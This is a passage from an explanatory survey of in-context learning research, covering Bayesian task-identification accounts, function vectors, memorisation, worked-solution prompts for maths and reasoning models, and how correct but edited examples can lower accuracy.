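The prior P(θ) is how common the concept was in training, and P(S, x | θ) is how probable the whole prompt is under that concept. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the weights on the concepts still have to be scaled to add up to 1. Each new example shifts weight towards the concepts that fit it, but the model's parameters don't change.

Prompts are odd documents, because no biography jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that the right concept, θ*, can win anyway if the examples carry enough information:

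Σⱼ KLⱼ(θ* ‖ θ) > ε_start + ε_delim, for every other concept θ

The sum runs over the tokens of one example. KLⱼ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two concepts' predictions for token j differ on average. The two ε terms are upper bounds on the error from the unnatural start of each example and from the separator before it. If the condition holds, the model's error approaches the lowest possible as the number of examples goes to infinity. If some rival concept is too similar for the condition to hold, the error still falls as each example gets longer. The input tokens count as evidence along with the label, which fits Min and colleagues' finding that unrelated input text did more damage than random labels.

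The proof covers artificial text from hidden Markov models, simple generators that move between unseen states at random and emit a token from each. Xie and colleagues generated about 10 million tokens of such text from five concepts and trained small transformers on it. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. It did not rise when the training text contained only one concept, and in-context learning also failed on prompts from concepts absent from training.

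That last failure suggests a strict limit, but what a model treats as a known task depends on its training. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) found in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* that small transformers behave like one of two Bayesian predictors. One averages over the exact tasks seen in training, and the other over the wider family those tasks came from. Training on more varied tasks made the second behaviour more likely, while training for longer could bring back the first.

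### Ordinary against reversed labels

A small calculation shows how the account treats wrong labels. Take just two candidate tasks, sorting film reviews with the ordinary labels and sorting them with the labels reversed. Suppose the prior odds are 99 to 1 for the ordinary mapping, and that under either mapping each label in the prompt is right with probability 0.9. A correct label then has probability 0.9 under the ordinary mapping and 0.1 under the reverse, so it multiplies the odds by 9. A wrong label divides them by 9:

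odds = 99 × 9^(correct labels − wrong labels)

The last column of the table averages the two mappings' predictions for the query, using the odds as weights.

| Labels in the prompt | Odds for the ordinary mapping | Probability of the ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 89% |
| 8 correct, 8 wrong | 99 | 89% |
| 1 wrong | 11 | 83% |
| 2 wrong | 1.2 | 54% |
| 3 wrong | 0.14 | 20% |

Half-correct labels leave the prediction unchanged, whereas a third wrong label in a row is enough to reverse it.

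The numbers 99 and 0.9 can't be right for real models, however. Random labels are rarely exactly half correct. In 23 percent of random draws of 16 labels, at least 10 are wrong, which would lower the odds to 0.015 or less. A learner with these settings would therefore reverse its answers on nearly a quarter of random-label prompts, far more damage than Min and colleagues saw. If the learner instead assumes that each label is right with probability 0.6, a wrong label divides the odds by only 1.5. Reversing the prediction then takes 12 more wrong labels than right ones, which almost never happens with 16 random labels.

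The account can also explain why random labels lowered the probability of the correct answer in Kossen and colleagues' tests, even where accuracy barely changed. A learner with the earlier trust of 0.9 might also consider a third candidate, that the labels are pure noise, with prior odds of 1,000 to 1 against it. Eight correct and eight wrong labels favour noise over the ordinary mapping by a factor of about 3,500. The learner would still choose the ordinary answer, but would give it a probability of only about 59 percent.

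Real models depart from the calculation in ways that changing its settings can't explain. Each additional flipped label should change the odds by the same factor, so with enough of them a model should adopt the reversed mapping completely, even if a stronger prior delays this. In Kossen and colleagues' tests, models never did, and a gap in certainty remained. The order of the examples shouldn't matter either, because multiplication gives the same product in any order, yet models favoured the mapping closest to the query. Even on Xie and colleagues' artificial data, reordering four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percent.

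*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tests a more basic requirement, the martingale property. Suppose a model gives heads a probability of 70 percent on the next toss of a coin. If it first generates an imaginary toss and then predicts the one after, its predictions should still average 70 percent, because imagined data contain no new information. Falck and colleagues found that language models violated this property, and that the models' uncertainty didn't change with more data in the way Bayesian learning requires. They regard the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian as falsified. Their results rule out exact Bayesian inference, but the Bayesian account can still be a useful approximation of which way examples push a prediction.

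More fundamentally, nobody can list the concepts in a commercial model or measure their priors. Because both are free to vary, the account can fit many results after the fact. It also doesn't explain how a network would carry out the calculation.

### A proof that identifies tasks

Xie and colleagues' main theorem needs infinitely many examples. In *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) proved a version for prompts of finite length that doesn't require hidden Markov models. They assume that the training text is a mixture of tasks, with nothing marking which passage belongs to which task, and that the model has learned this mixture almost perfectly. Each task must be reasonably common and give every token at least some minimum probability, and passages on either side of a line break must be nearly independent within it. The tasks must also differ clearly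 from one another, and within a task the best label must be clearly more probable than the others.

Under these assumptions, for any tolerances ε and δ, enough training text and enough examples guarantee with probability at least 1 − δ that the model's error rate is within ε of the lowest possible. The required number of examples grows only polynomially as the tolerances shrink. The central step compares how probable the prompt is under a wrong task θ and under the right one:

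P(prompt | θ) / P(prompt | θ*)

This ratio falls exponentially with the number of examples, so the right task soon dominates the average. Wies and colleagues show that the result holds even with randomly flipped labels. They conclude that in-context learning in this setting "is more about identifying the task than about learning it".

The proof by Wies and colleagues still holds when labels are random because the inputs alone can identify the task, for example by distinguishing film reviews from news topics. It does not cover reversed labels, because ordinary and reversed sentiment tasks have identical inputs and differ only in the label. The proof requires the divergence between any two tasks to exceed log(1/(c₁c₂)), where c₂ is the minimum probability of a token and c₁, which is at most 1, measures how independent neighbouring passages are. The label in this setting is a single token, so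 two tasks with identical inputs can diverge by at most log(1/c₂), which cannot exceed the required threshold because c₁ is at most 1.

It also assumes that the training mixture included the task. Wies and colleagues leave open whether models can learn tasks outside the mixture, but mention evidence from Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues that they can learn some. Accounts in which a transformer imitates gradient descent on its examples address that question more directly, but mostly for small models trained on known functions.

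### Function vectors

If examples select a task, the model's activations should contain some trace of the selection. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports such a trace, called a function vector. It is a direction in the activations, extracted from prompts with examples, that can be moved to a prompt without examples and make the model do the same task there.

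The extraction relies on attention heads, the components of a transformer that carry information from one token's position to another's. For a task such as giving the opposite of a word, Todd and colleagues collected prompts that the model answered correctly and averaged each head's output at the last token. They then shuffled the answers among the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrated the task. In these shuffled prompts, they replaced the output of one head at a time with its average from the intact prompts, and measured the effect:

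effect of a head = P(correct answer | shuffled prompt, head replaced) − P(correct answer | shuffled prompt)

Of GPT-J's 448 attention heads, they kept the 10 with the largest average effect. The function vector is the sum of those heads' average outputs for the task. To test it, they added it to the activations at the last token, about a third of the way through the layers. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks, including opposites, capital cities and translation from English into French.

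| Prompt | GPT-J | GPT-J with vector | Llama 2 70B | Llama 2 70B with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 5.5% | 57.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |
| Shuffled answers | 39.1% | 90.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

These figures cover only queries that the model got right with 10 proper examples, so they measure how much of that ability the vector restores. The vector for opposites also worked in ordinary sentences. When given "When I think of the word [word], it usually means", GPT-J produced the opposite 0.3 percent of the time without the vector and 67.7 percent with it.

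Without the vector, prompts with shuffled answers still did far better than prompts with no examples. The pairings were useless, but the answers presumably still showed what kind of answer the task calls for, such as a capital city. A function vector often carries this information too, but Todd and colleagues found that the information alone wasn't enough to rebuild a working vector.

Adding the vector in late layers had little effect, which suggests that the vector triggers a procedure in later layers rather than performing the task itself. This is close to task recognition. How the later layers produce the answer remains unexplained.

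The choice of heads also depends on the method. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) presents another way of selecting them, and on one task the two methods had only 2 of 10 heads in common. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) extends vector extraction from examples to other kinds of task prompt.

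*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) connects such interventions to the Bayesian account. Steering means adding a direction for some concept to the activations, with a chosen strength m. The paper models the odds between two concepts as a sum:

log odds = log prior odds + log evidence from the examples + a × m

The constant a converts steering strength into evidence. In the film-review calculation with a trust of 0.9, the prior contributes log 99, or about 4.6, and each wrong label subtracts about 2.2. Steering towards the ordinary mapping with a × m = 2.2 would therefore cancel one wrong label. The model's predictions of how many examples one concept needs to overtake the other correlated at 0.97 with the observed numbers, so examples and steering can substitute for each other, at least for the concepts in these tests.

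### One example's share of the vector

Todd and colleagues averaged over many prompts, which hides what any single example contributes. In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Entang Wang, Hahn and colleagues extracted a vector from each prompt and split it into each example's contribution. They used six Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 27 billion weights, ten word-mapping tasks, and prompts of 3, 5 or 10 examples.

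To isolate one example, they blocked attention so that the last token could draw only on that example and the query, and recorded the resulting vector vᵢ. They then tried to rebuild the vector v of the full prompt as a weighted sum:

v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

The weights w had to be the same for a whole batch of prompts, which makes the test stricter because each weight belongs to a position in the prompt and can't adapt to particular words. The rebuilt vectors had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 with the real ones, where 1 means the same direction. The sum explained at least 87.5 percent of the variation on average. When added to prompts without examples, the rebuilt vectors also recovered most of the accuracy that the real ones gave.

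When the researchers instead used single-example vectors from other prompts for the same task, the cosine similarity was still often 0.80 to 0.85. Much of each vector is therefore common to the task, and only the improvement over this control depends on the particular examples. In a small check of 20-example prompts on two models and two tasks, the sum explained 69 to 90 percent of the variation, so it may describe long prompts less well.

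Examples don't contribute equally. In a past-tense task, "let: let" fits both forming the past tense and copying the word, while "make: made" fits only forming the past tense. Researchers mixed ambiguous and clear examples, then compared the normal model with one in which examples couldn't attend to each other. When three of the ten examples were clear, those three received 32 percent of the attention on examples in the restricted model, about their proportional share, and 61 percent in the normal model. Attention between examples lets the model give more weight to those that identify the task.

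This could improve the vector by changing which examples the last token attends to, or by changing the information it takes from them. The researchers switched each change on and off separately. Across 180 combinations of model, task and prompt with ambiguous examples, attending to better examples raised accuracy by at least 5 points in 146, and changing the information taken from them did so in 56.

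They tentatively connect these results to the experiments with random labels. Attention may give more weight to informative examples, and the sum may average out the noise from the rest. But an ambiguous example is still correct, so their tests don't show how the model handles a wrong one. Averaging also couldn't cancel the errors if every label were flipped, because they would all point the same way.

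The weighted sum may instead help explain why flipped labels never fully override the ordinary ones. Bayesian evidence grows with every example, but an attention head computes an average, and averaging 50 vectors that point the same way needn't give a longer vector than averaging 5. If later layers combine this bounded signal with a strong preference for the ordinary labels, the gap that Kossen and colleagues saw could persist however many examples the prompt contains. The researchers didn't test this, and their tasks are simple mappings from one word or name to another. It is unknown whether a judgement about a whole text has a vector that divides as neatly.

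### Memorised training data

Examples may also direct a model to the dataset they come from, which is much narrower than a task. Golchin, Surdeanu and colleagues (2024) investigated this in *Memorization in In-Context Learning*, using a 2023 version of GPT-4. They took 200 training items from each of four public datasets that GPT-4 had probably seen in training: WNLI and RTE (inference tasks), TREC (questions to sort by type) and DBpedia (descriptions of Wikipedia articles). They gave the model the first part of each item, asked for the rest, and counted exact and nearly exact completions as memorised.

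With no examples, GPT-4 completed 11 to 16.5 percent of the items, depending on the dataset. It completed 18 to 63.5 percent with 25 or 50 other items in the prompt, and 24 to 75 percent with 100 or 200. Removing the labels made little difference on most of the datasets. If such recall also helps with classification, it would be another reason random labels do so little harm on well-known benchmarks.

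Golchin and colleagues compared memorisation with accuracy on the ordinary task. The two rose together on WNLI, TREC and DBpedia, with correlations of 1.00, 0.91 and 0.88. On RTE, where memorisation stayed low and examples didn't improve accuracy, the correlation was −0.30. But each correlation comes from only five prompt sizes, and any two quantities that increase with the number of examples will correlate. Accuracy was also higher on memorised items than on others, but those items may have been easier.

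A model may be able to complete some items without having memorized them. One WNLI item begins "Pete envies Martin although he is very successful", and the expected second sentence is "Pete is very successful". A model that has seen the pattern in 25 other items could work this out without having read the dataset. Repeating the test on new items of the same kind, written after the model's training ended, would show how many of the extra completions come from the pattern alone.

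## Worked solutions as examples for strong models in mathematics

Since 2022, few-shot prompts for mathematics problems have commonly used chain-of-thought examples, which show every step of each solution. Such examples could teach a model how to reason, not just which task to do or which labels are allowed. But recent models already write out their steps without examples, and in several experiments from 2025, worked solutions added little to their accuracy or lowered it.

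### A scoring error that favoured examples

Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, compared prompts with and without worked solutions on two public problem sets. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions at primary-school level, most of which take three or four steps. MATH has 5,000 harder problems from high-school competitions. The models were instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5, LLaMA 3, Gemma 2 and Ministral, with 0.5 to 72 billion weights. Every prompt told the model to reason step by step and to put its final answer in a box, written `\boxed{}`, so the zero-shot prompt lacked only the solved problems.

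On GSM8K, two widely used evaluation programs, OpenCompass and Open-Instruct, took the last number in the output as the answer, even if the model had put a different number in a box as its final answer. If a model added a remark containing another number after its answer, the program recorded the wrong one. In one problem about walking speed, the model correctly boxed 6 but the program recorded 12. The worked examples all ended with "So the answer is" and the number, so a model that imitated them also tended to end with its answer. Part of the apparent benefit of examples therefore came from helping the evaluation program find the answer.

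When Cheng and colleagues read the answer from the box instead, zero-shot scores on GSM8K rose above all the few-shot scores. That first comparison unfairly favored zero-shot prompting, because they corrected only the zero-shot scores. Their later comparisons are better evidence because they use the corrected scoring throughout.

They also masked parts of the examples while keeping the old scoring. They replaced the questions with "xxx", then also the solutions except for the closing phrase "So the answer is", and finally everything. Accuracy fell at each stage. It was still above the uncorrected zero-shot level when only the closing phrase remained, and returned to that level when everything was masked. This fits Min and colleagues' finding that format is one of the things examples contribute, but the old scoring makes it impossible to tell how much of each drop came from losing format and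 how much from losing reasoning.

### Zero-shot against eight solved problems

With the scoring corrected, prompts with eight solved problems usually scored no higher than prompts with none. Cheng and colleagues chose the problems from the training data in several ways, including at random, by preferring solutions with many steps, and by balancing relevance to the query against variety. On MATH, almost every prompt with examples scored below the zero-shot prompt. On GSM8K, a few scored around 0.2 percentage points higher, or about three questions out of 1,319.

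Examples can change many answers while barely changing the score. LLaMA 3.1 8B got 183 GSM8K questions wrong without examples and 182 wrong with eight, but only 91 questions were wrong both times. The examples fixed 92 answers and spoiled 91 others. Any change to a prompt might cause a similar reshuffling, so this is not evidence that the model learned from the solutions. The changed answers do count against the stronger claim by Cheng and colleagues that models tend to ignore examples.

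Weaker models benefited more. LLaMA 3.2 1B gained significantly from examples, as did two older models with 7 billion weights, LLaMA 2 and the first Qwen. LLaMA 3.2 3B and the recent Qwen2.5 1.5B did best without them. Size alone can't explain this, because the two older models are more than twice as large as either of these. Cheng and colleagues suggest that newer models have seen so much step-by-step reasoning in training that they no longer need to see it in the prompt. This would reconcile their results with earlier studies in which the choice of examples mattered a great deal.

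### Better solutions and scrambled ones

Traditional worked solutions are short, and a strong model may reason better than the examples it is given. Cheng and colleagues therefore replaced the traditional solutions with ones written by two stronger models, Qwen2.5-Max and DeepSeek-R1. R1 is a reasoning model, trained to write a long chain of thought in which it checks and corrects itself before answering. Its solution to a simple question about a jigsaw puzzle runs to several paragraphs and includes remarks such as "Wait, let me make sure I read that correctly."

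These solutions generally worked better than the traditional ones for Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters. In a few settings they also beat the zero-shot prompt, for instance when the 72-billion-parameter model was given six Qwen2.5-Max solutions on MATH. But most of the improvement only made up for the harm done by the traditional examples.

Cheng and colleagues next damaged the solutions by replacing half of the tokens with "XXX", replacing every word, or shuffling the words into nonsense, while leaving the example questions readable. In most settings accuracy barely changed, and the largest model sometimes did slightly better with half the tokens missing. They conclude that the models rely on the instruction and their own abilities. But the intact solutions had added little, so there was little benefit for the damage to remove. The test does show that strong models can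 cope with a prompt full of nonsense, but it is weaker evidence of how they use good examples.

Their attention analysis is even weaker. It found that Qwen2.5 7B gave little attention to the examples while writing its answer. The main illustration uses only one question and one attention head, and low attention to each token of a long passage can add up to a large total.

### Reasoning models that do worse with good examples

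DeepSeek had evaluated R1 without examples because it was concerned that they would lower the model's scores. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested whether poor-quality examples were the reason for lower scores. For each test question, they retrieved as examples R1's solutions to the most similar problems in a collection of 114,000. The test questions came from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

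All five models did worse with these examples than without, and adding more examples lowered accuracy further. On the AIME, accuracy fell by roughly 6 to 16 percent with one example and by up to 35 percent with three. On GPQA, it fell by 1 to 5 percent with one example and by 4 to 8 percent with three. Two of the models, with 7 and 32 billion weights, had been trained on R1's own solutions, so a mismatch between the style of the examples and the training data is unlikely to explain why those two did worse.

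Wang and colleagues split the process into two stages. Let x be the question, D the examples, z the model's reasoning and y its answer:

P(y, z | x, D) = P(z | x, D) × P(y | x, z, D)

Worked examples can damage a model's reasoning, the step from reasoning to answer, or both. An analysis of individual failures found two mechanisms. In semantic misguidance, the model treats a similar problem as the same problem and copies its steps. In strategy transfer failure, the model doesn't extract the useful method from the example or applies it wrongly.

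In one reported case of strategy transfer failure, the task is to choose chairs from a row of 16 so that no chosen chair has both neighbours chosen. The worked example forbids adjacent pairs and lists them one by one. The model should have used the same listing method to rule out three chosen chairs in a row, but it copied the rule against pairs and solved a different problem.

Wang and colleagues' case of semantic misguidance is less convincing, because the step they count as wrongly copied is true. The question asks about eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. The example used the same digits for another purpose and split them into two groups that each add up to about 18. The model then stated that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions must each add up to 18. This follows from divisibility by 11, which requires the two sums to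 differ by a multiple of 11. All the digits together add up to 36, so the difference must be even, which leaves 0 or 22. A difference of 22 would need four different digits that add up to 7, but the smallest possible sum is 10. The model may still have copied the step without justifying it.

Wang and colleagues got better evidence that the examples interfere when the model gives its answer by letting it reason with an example in the prompt, then deleting the example before it answered. The model did better than when the example stayed in place, but still not as well as with no examples at all. So some of the harm occurs at the answer stage, and the rest probably occurs during the reasoning. Length may also contribute, because R1's solutions are long and each one makes the prompt much longer. A prompt with unrelated text of the same length would be a useful comparison.

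### Turning examples into advice

*From Harm to Help* proposes a remedy called Insight-to-Solve (I2S). The model first lists similarities and differences between the example question and the new one. It then uses this comparison and the example's solution to write an analysis of which techniques should carry over. Finally, it solves the new question with only that analysis in view, so it can't copy steps from the original solution. A longer version, I2S+, adds rounds in which the model suggests changes to its reasoning, reviews them and applies the best one.

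The table shows AIME accuracy in percent. R1-Distill models are Qwen models trained on R1's output. Self-refinement and voting don't need examples. In self-refinement, a model criticises and revises its own draft. In voting, it solves the problem 32 times and gives the most common answer.

| Model | Direct answer | I2S | I2S+ | Self-refinement | 32 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 42.0 | 48.0 | 51.3 | 45.3 | 52.0 |
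| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 50.0 | 54.0 | 60.0 | 56.7 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.0 | 41.3 | 42.7 | 34.7 | 44.7 |

I2S+ clearly improves on a direct answer but uses far more computation. Voting, which takes roughly as many model calls, did slightly better on the AIME for all three models. On GPQA, I2S+ beat voting for two of the three, most clearly for the 14-billion-parameter model (63.0 against 60.3 percent). The AIME differences are tiny. The competition has 30 problems a year, and Wang and colleagues averaged five runs, so a difference of 2 points is 3 answers out of 150. The results show that examples can become harmless or mildly useful if a model processes them first, but not that the examples cause most of the gain.

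OpenAI's GPT-4.1 improved more with I2S, from 34 to 48 percent on the AIME. GPT-4.1 is not a reasoning model, so I2S, which makes it compare, analyse and then solve, may help partly by making it reason for longer.

### Written reasoning against direct answers

Reasoning can interfere with a model's use of examples even when the examples contain no worked solutions. In *The Curse of CoT*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 16 models pairs of inputs and outputs that followed a hidden rule, and asked for the output of a new input. The nine datasets included coloured grids that change according to a pattern, number lists transformed by a function, and translations into artificial languages. The examples were the same in every condition, and the only difference was whether the model answered immediately or wrote out its reasoning first.

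Zheng and colleagues found that immediate answers scored 5.1 percentage points higher on average than answers with reasoning, a relative gain of 20.4 percent. This implies averages of about 30 percent and 25 percent. The gap was largest for grids and other symbolic tasks. On the two datasets where they could vary the number of examples, the gap widened as the number rose from 3 to 15.

The first is the distance between the examples and the answer, which reasoning increases by several hundred tokens. When models had to recite Shakespeare sonnets before answering, accuracy generally fell as the recitation got longer. In another test, Zheng and colleagues moved the model's reasoning in front of the examples, so that the answer came right after them. Accuracy rose substantially but stayed lower than when models answered immediately.

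Distance therefore can't be the whole explanation, and on two datasets reciting irrelevant text even did less harm than reasoning. The other cause is that models are bad at putting the rule into words. They were better at applying a rule that Zheng and colleagues gave them than at working it out from the examples. In MiniSCAN, a small artificial language, models both stated the rule correctly and could apply it in only 5.3 percent of cases, yet they answered 16.7 percent of questions correctly when they reasoned. Many correct answers thus came with a wrong explanation. Models seem to pick up some patterns from examples without being able to state them, and a wrong statement can lead them away from the right answer.

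Zheng and colleagues also tested three early reasoning models on three of the datasets. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 26.8 percent, about the same as the immediate answers of DeepSeek-V3 (26.5) and slightly below those of Gemini 1.5 Pro (28.4). OpenAI's o1-mini and Alibaba's QwQ-32B scored much lower, at 18.7 and 13.5 percent. On average, the reasoning models generated 40 times as many tokens as the others. These models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are a poor guide to what reasoning models can infer from examples in late 2026.

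This result comes from pattern tasks, which can't be solved without examples because only the examples contain the rule. A maths question in GSM8K, by contrast, contains everything needed to solve it, so a capable model can do without examples.

### Conventions for dates and times

Calendar questions lie between these cases. A model may know how to add minutes but not which convention the questioner wants. On the night when clocks go forward, one minute after 1:59 is 3:00, and some local times don't exist. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) tests such questions and accepts only an exact match with the expected answer in a fixed notation. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to 500 realistic questions. The examples always match the type of question and have no reasoning steps, and prompts with examples also include the written rules.

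| Model | Minimal instruction | Written rules | Rules and 2 examples | Rules and 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 12.0 | 30.2 | 36.8 | 41.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10.2 | 13.2 | 41.0 | 51.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 17.0 | 20.8 | 33.8 | 35.8 |
| Phi-4 14B | 28.0 | 45.0 | 42.2 | 46.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 57.8 | 63.0 | 71.2 | 63.6 |
| GPT-5 nano | 73.2 | 73.0 | 76.6 | 67.8 |

Most of Gemma's rise from 12.0 to 36.8 percent came from the written rules, which added 18.2 points, while the two examples added the other 6.6. Qwen, by contrast, gained 3 points from the rules and nearly 28 from the first two examples. Phi-4 gained nothing from two examples once it had the rules.

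Some of these gains come from correct notation. With the rules alone, only 64.2 percent of Qwen's answers had a valid form, compared with 96.2 percent after two examples. But the share of correct answers among the valid ones also doubled, from about 21 to 43 percent, so notation accounts for only part of Qwen's gain. Gemma's answers all had a valid form with the rules alone, although the examples may still have shown it which of the five permitted forms each type of question required.

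The drop in the two commercial models' scores at eight examples is probably an artefact of missing answers, which the evaluation counts as wrong. It recorded only 478 answers per model with two examples and 412 with eight. Among the recorded answers, GPT-5 nano was right 80 percent of the time with two examples and 82 percent with eight, and Gemini was right 74 and 77 percent of the time. Unless the missing questions were unusually easy, the additional examples did no harm.

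### Output format in audio models

The effect on format is clearest in models that take sound as input. *When Demonstrations Fail* (Piao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested six of these models on transcribing speech, recognising a speaker's emotion or gender, and answering questions about recordings. The models also had to follow a format, such as writing everything in capitals or giving explicit reasoning steps. One example raised the share of correctly formatted answers from 60.1 to 98.6 percent for Phi-4-Multimodal and from 66.8 to 98.0 percent for BLSP-Emo. Task performance hardly changed with up to eight examples, even when these included reasoning written by a stronger model.

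Piao and colleagues then removed the written format instructions, so that a model had to infer the format from the examples. DeSTA2.5-Audio's share of correctly formatted answers dropped from 98.9 to 71.4 percent, averaged over prompts with one to eight examples. When they removed the task description too, models also did worse at short-answer tasks, with the clearest drops in one model's transcription and another's gender recognition. Examples therefore worked well alongside instructions but could not reliably replace them. Shuffling the labels among the examples indicated that, as in text models, the examples mainly conveyed the allowed answers and their format.

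### What developers recommend

Large developers give different advice about examples. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices* recommends trying a prompt without examples first and adding a few only if the output has more complex requirements. It warns that examples that don't closely match the instructions may produce poor results, and it describes asking a reasoning model to "think step by step" as unnecessary. The guide covers o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI now lists it under legacy products. *Using GPT-6.2*, OpenAI's guide to its current models, gives no advice on few-shot examples.

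Google's *Prompt design strategies* takes the opposite position for Gemini and recommends always including examples. It says one of their main purposes is to show the response format, and warns that too many can make the model follow them too closely. It also suggests that clear examples can replace instructions, whereas Google Cloud's *Include few-shot examples* tells users always to combine the two. The results for audio models support combining them.

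Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, calls examples one of the most reliable ways to control format, tone and structure. An older version, still available in October 2025, advised three to five examples and said "More examples = better performance". The current guide recommends "a few well-crafted examples" and omits the claim about performance.

Anthropic also says that worked examples help its models when they reason, which seems to contradict *From Harm to Help*. But it recommends that each example give a problem, the method to apply and the expected answer, which is closer to the short analysis in I2S than to a full R1 solution. Anthropic's models are also much stronger than the ones Wang and colleagues tested with raw solutions. Anthropic's guide doesn't include measurements that would show whether the form of the examples or the strength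 of the models explains the different results.

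## Correct examples that lower accuracy, and the effect of adding more

A correct example can mislead a model, whether it is a worked solution or just a film review with its label. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, rewrote the inputs of examples while keeping every label correct. In the worst case, accuracy on an easy sentiment task fell from 100 to 57 percent. Adding more correct examples isn't always safe either. Experiments with hundreds or thousands of examples have found gains on some tasks and losses on others.

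### Correctness and utility

Qiu and colleagues distinguish an example's correctness from its utility. An example is correct if it has the label that the task's rule g assigns to its input:

yᵢ = g(xᵢ)

Its utility is the difference that removing it makes to the model's error rate:

utility of example i = error rate without example i − error rate with example i

Suppose a model gets 12 percent of queries wrong with eight examples in the prompt, but 10 percent wrong without the third. The third example then has a utility of −2 percentage points, even if its label is correct. Correctness depends only on the example and the rule, but utility also depends on the model, the rest of the prompt and the queries, so the same example can raise accuracy on one set of queries and lower it on another.

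Qiu and colleagues edited between a quarter and all of the examples in a prompt at once, so the accuracies they report measure the combined effect of these edits, not how useful any single example is.

### Negated film reviews

The main test used SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, with 32 examples in each prompt. Each edit reversed the sentiment of an example and updated its label. For instance, changing "can" to "can't" in "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" changed the label from positive to negative. The queries stayed unedited. Every example and query came with an instruction that named the task and the two allowed labels. Qiu and colleagues ran each condition with 100 random seeds, which determined which examples they edited.

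As a control, they replaced the reviews with neutral facts such as "The sun rises in the east." The table shows percent accuracy on ordinary reviews for 8 of their 15 models.

| Model | No examples | 32 unedited | 24 of 32 edited | All edited | All neutral facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 96.4 | 100.0 | 80.3 | 56.9 | 85.6 |
| Llama 2 70B | 97.3 | 100.0 | 97.1 | 87.6 | 99.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.2 | 98.9 | 90.9 | 66.0 | 95.1 |
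| Llama 3.1 70B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 90.0 | 96.8 | 95.7 | 92.1 | 94.9 |
| Gemma 4 2B | 100.0 | 99.8 | 95.9 | 83.2 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.0 | 92.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 99.4 | 100.0 |

With every example edited, Llama 2 7B did little better than guessing. Smaller models generally lost more, though Llama 2 13B kept 97.3 percent while the 70B version fell to 87.6. (The paper's discussion gives 96.4 and 98.2 percent as the unedited scores of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, but its tables show that these are the scores without examples.)

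The effect appears only when a large share of the examples are edited. With 8 of the 32 edited, no model lost more than 1.5 points. The task was also so easy that good examples could barely raise accuracy. All the zero-shot scores are whole multiples of 1/110, so the test set probably had only 110 sentences.

### Shifted evidence or reversed labels

Qiu and colleagues explain the losses as a shift in the evidence that the prompt supplies. On this view, a model infers more from its examples than the task. It also infers what the inputs look like and which of their features matter. Suppose the model gives example i a weight wᵢ, with all the weights adding up to 1, and let m be the total weight on edited examples. Removing one edited example changes m to:

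(m − wᵢ) / (1 − wᵢ)

With 16 of 32 examples edited and equal weights, m falls from 0.5 to about 0.484. To a first approximation, the utility of the edited example is then:

utility ≈ −[wᵢ(1 − m) / (1 − wᵢ)] × (rise in error per unit of m)

An edited example is thus harmful whenever more edited evidence raises the error rate. This nearly restates the observation, and nobody has measured the weights. But the account also predicts that edited examples should help when the queries are negated reviews too, and this prediction could more easily be proved wrong. The next table gives accuracy on such queries.

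| Model | No examples | 32 unedited | 32 edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 93.6 | 48.0 | 88.7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 79.1 | 37.3 | 99.2 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 84.5 | 46.1 | 93.9 |
| Gemma 4 2B | 52.7 | 46.1 | 28.8 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 58.2 | 39.2 | 15.8 |

The prediction held for 11 of the 15 models. The middle column shows the effect of shifting only the queries. Its examples are ordinary reviews with ordinary labels, but on negated queries they lowered the accuracy of 11 models below what it was without examples.

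Gemma 4 2B and Qwen3.5 2B are exceptions. With an accuracy of 15.8 percent, Qwen3.5 2B mostly gave the opposite of the correct answer, as it would if it relied on words like "wonderful" and ignored "can't". Examples full of correctly labelled negations should have corrected this, but accuracy got worse.

For most models, the instruction and the control with neutral facts make it unlikely that the edits lower accuracy by stopping the model from recognising the task. However, Llama 2 7B lost 14 points with neutral facts, so part of its much larger loss with edited reviews may come from having no useful examples left.

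The edited reviews may also work like flipped labels. If a model gives little weight to "can't", the example in effect pairs "wonderful" with the label "negative". That would explain why accuracy fell towards 50 percent, as it did when Krishna Kumar flipped the labels of film reviews for Llama 3.1 8B. Qiu and colleagues suggest something similar, that the model may learn reversal as part of the rule. But then the main change is in how words relate to labels, and "evidence shift" is a rather general name for that. Separating the two explanations would require edits that change the inputs without turning the sentiment of their words against the label.

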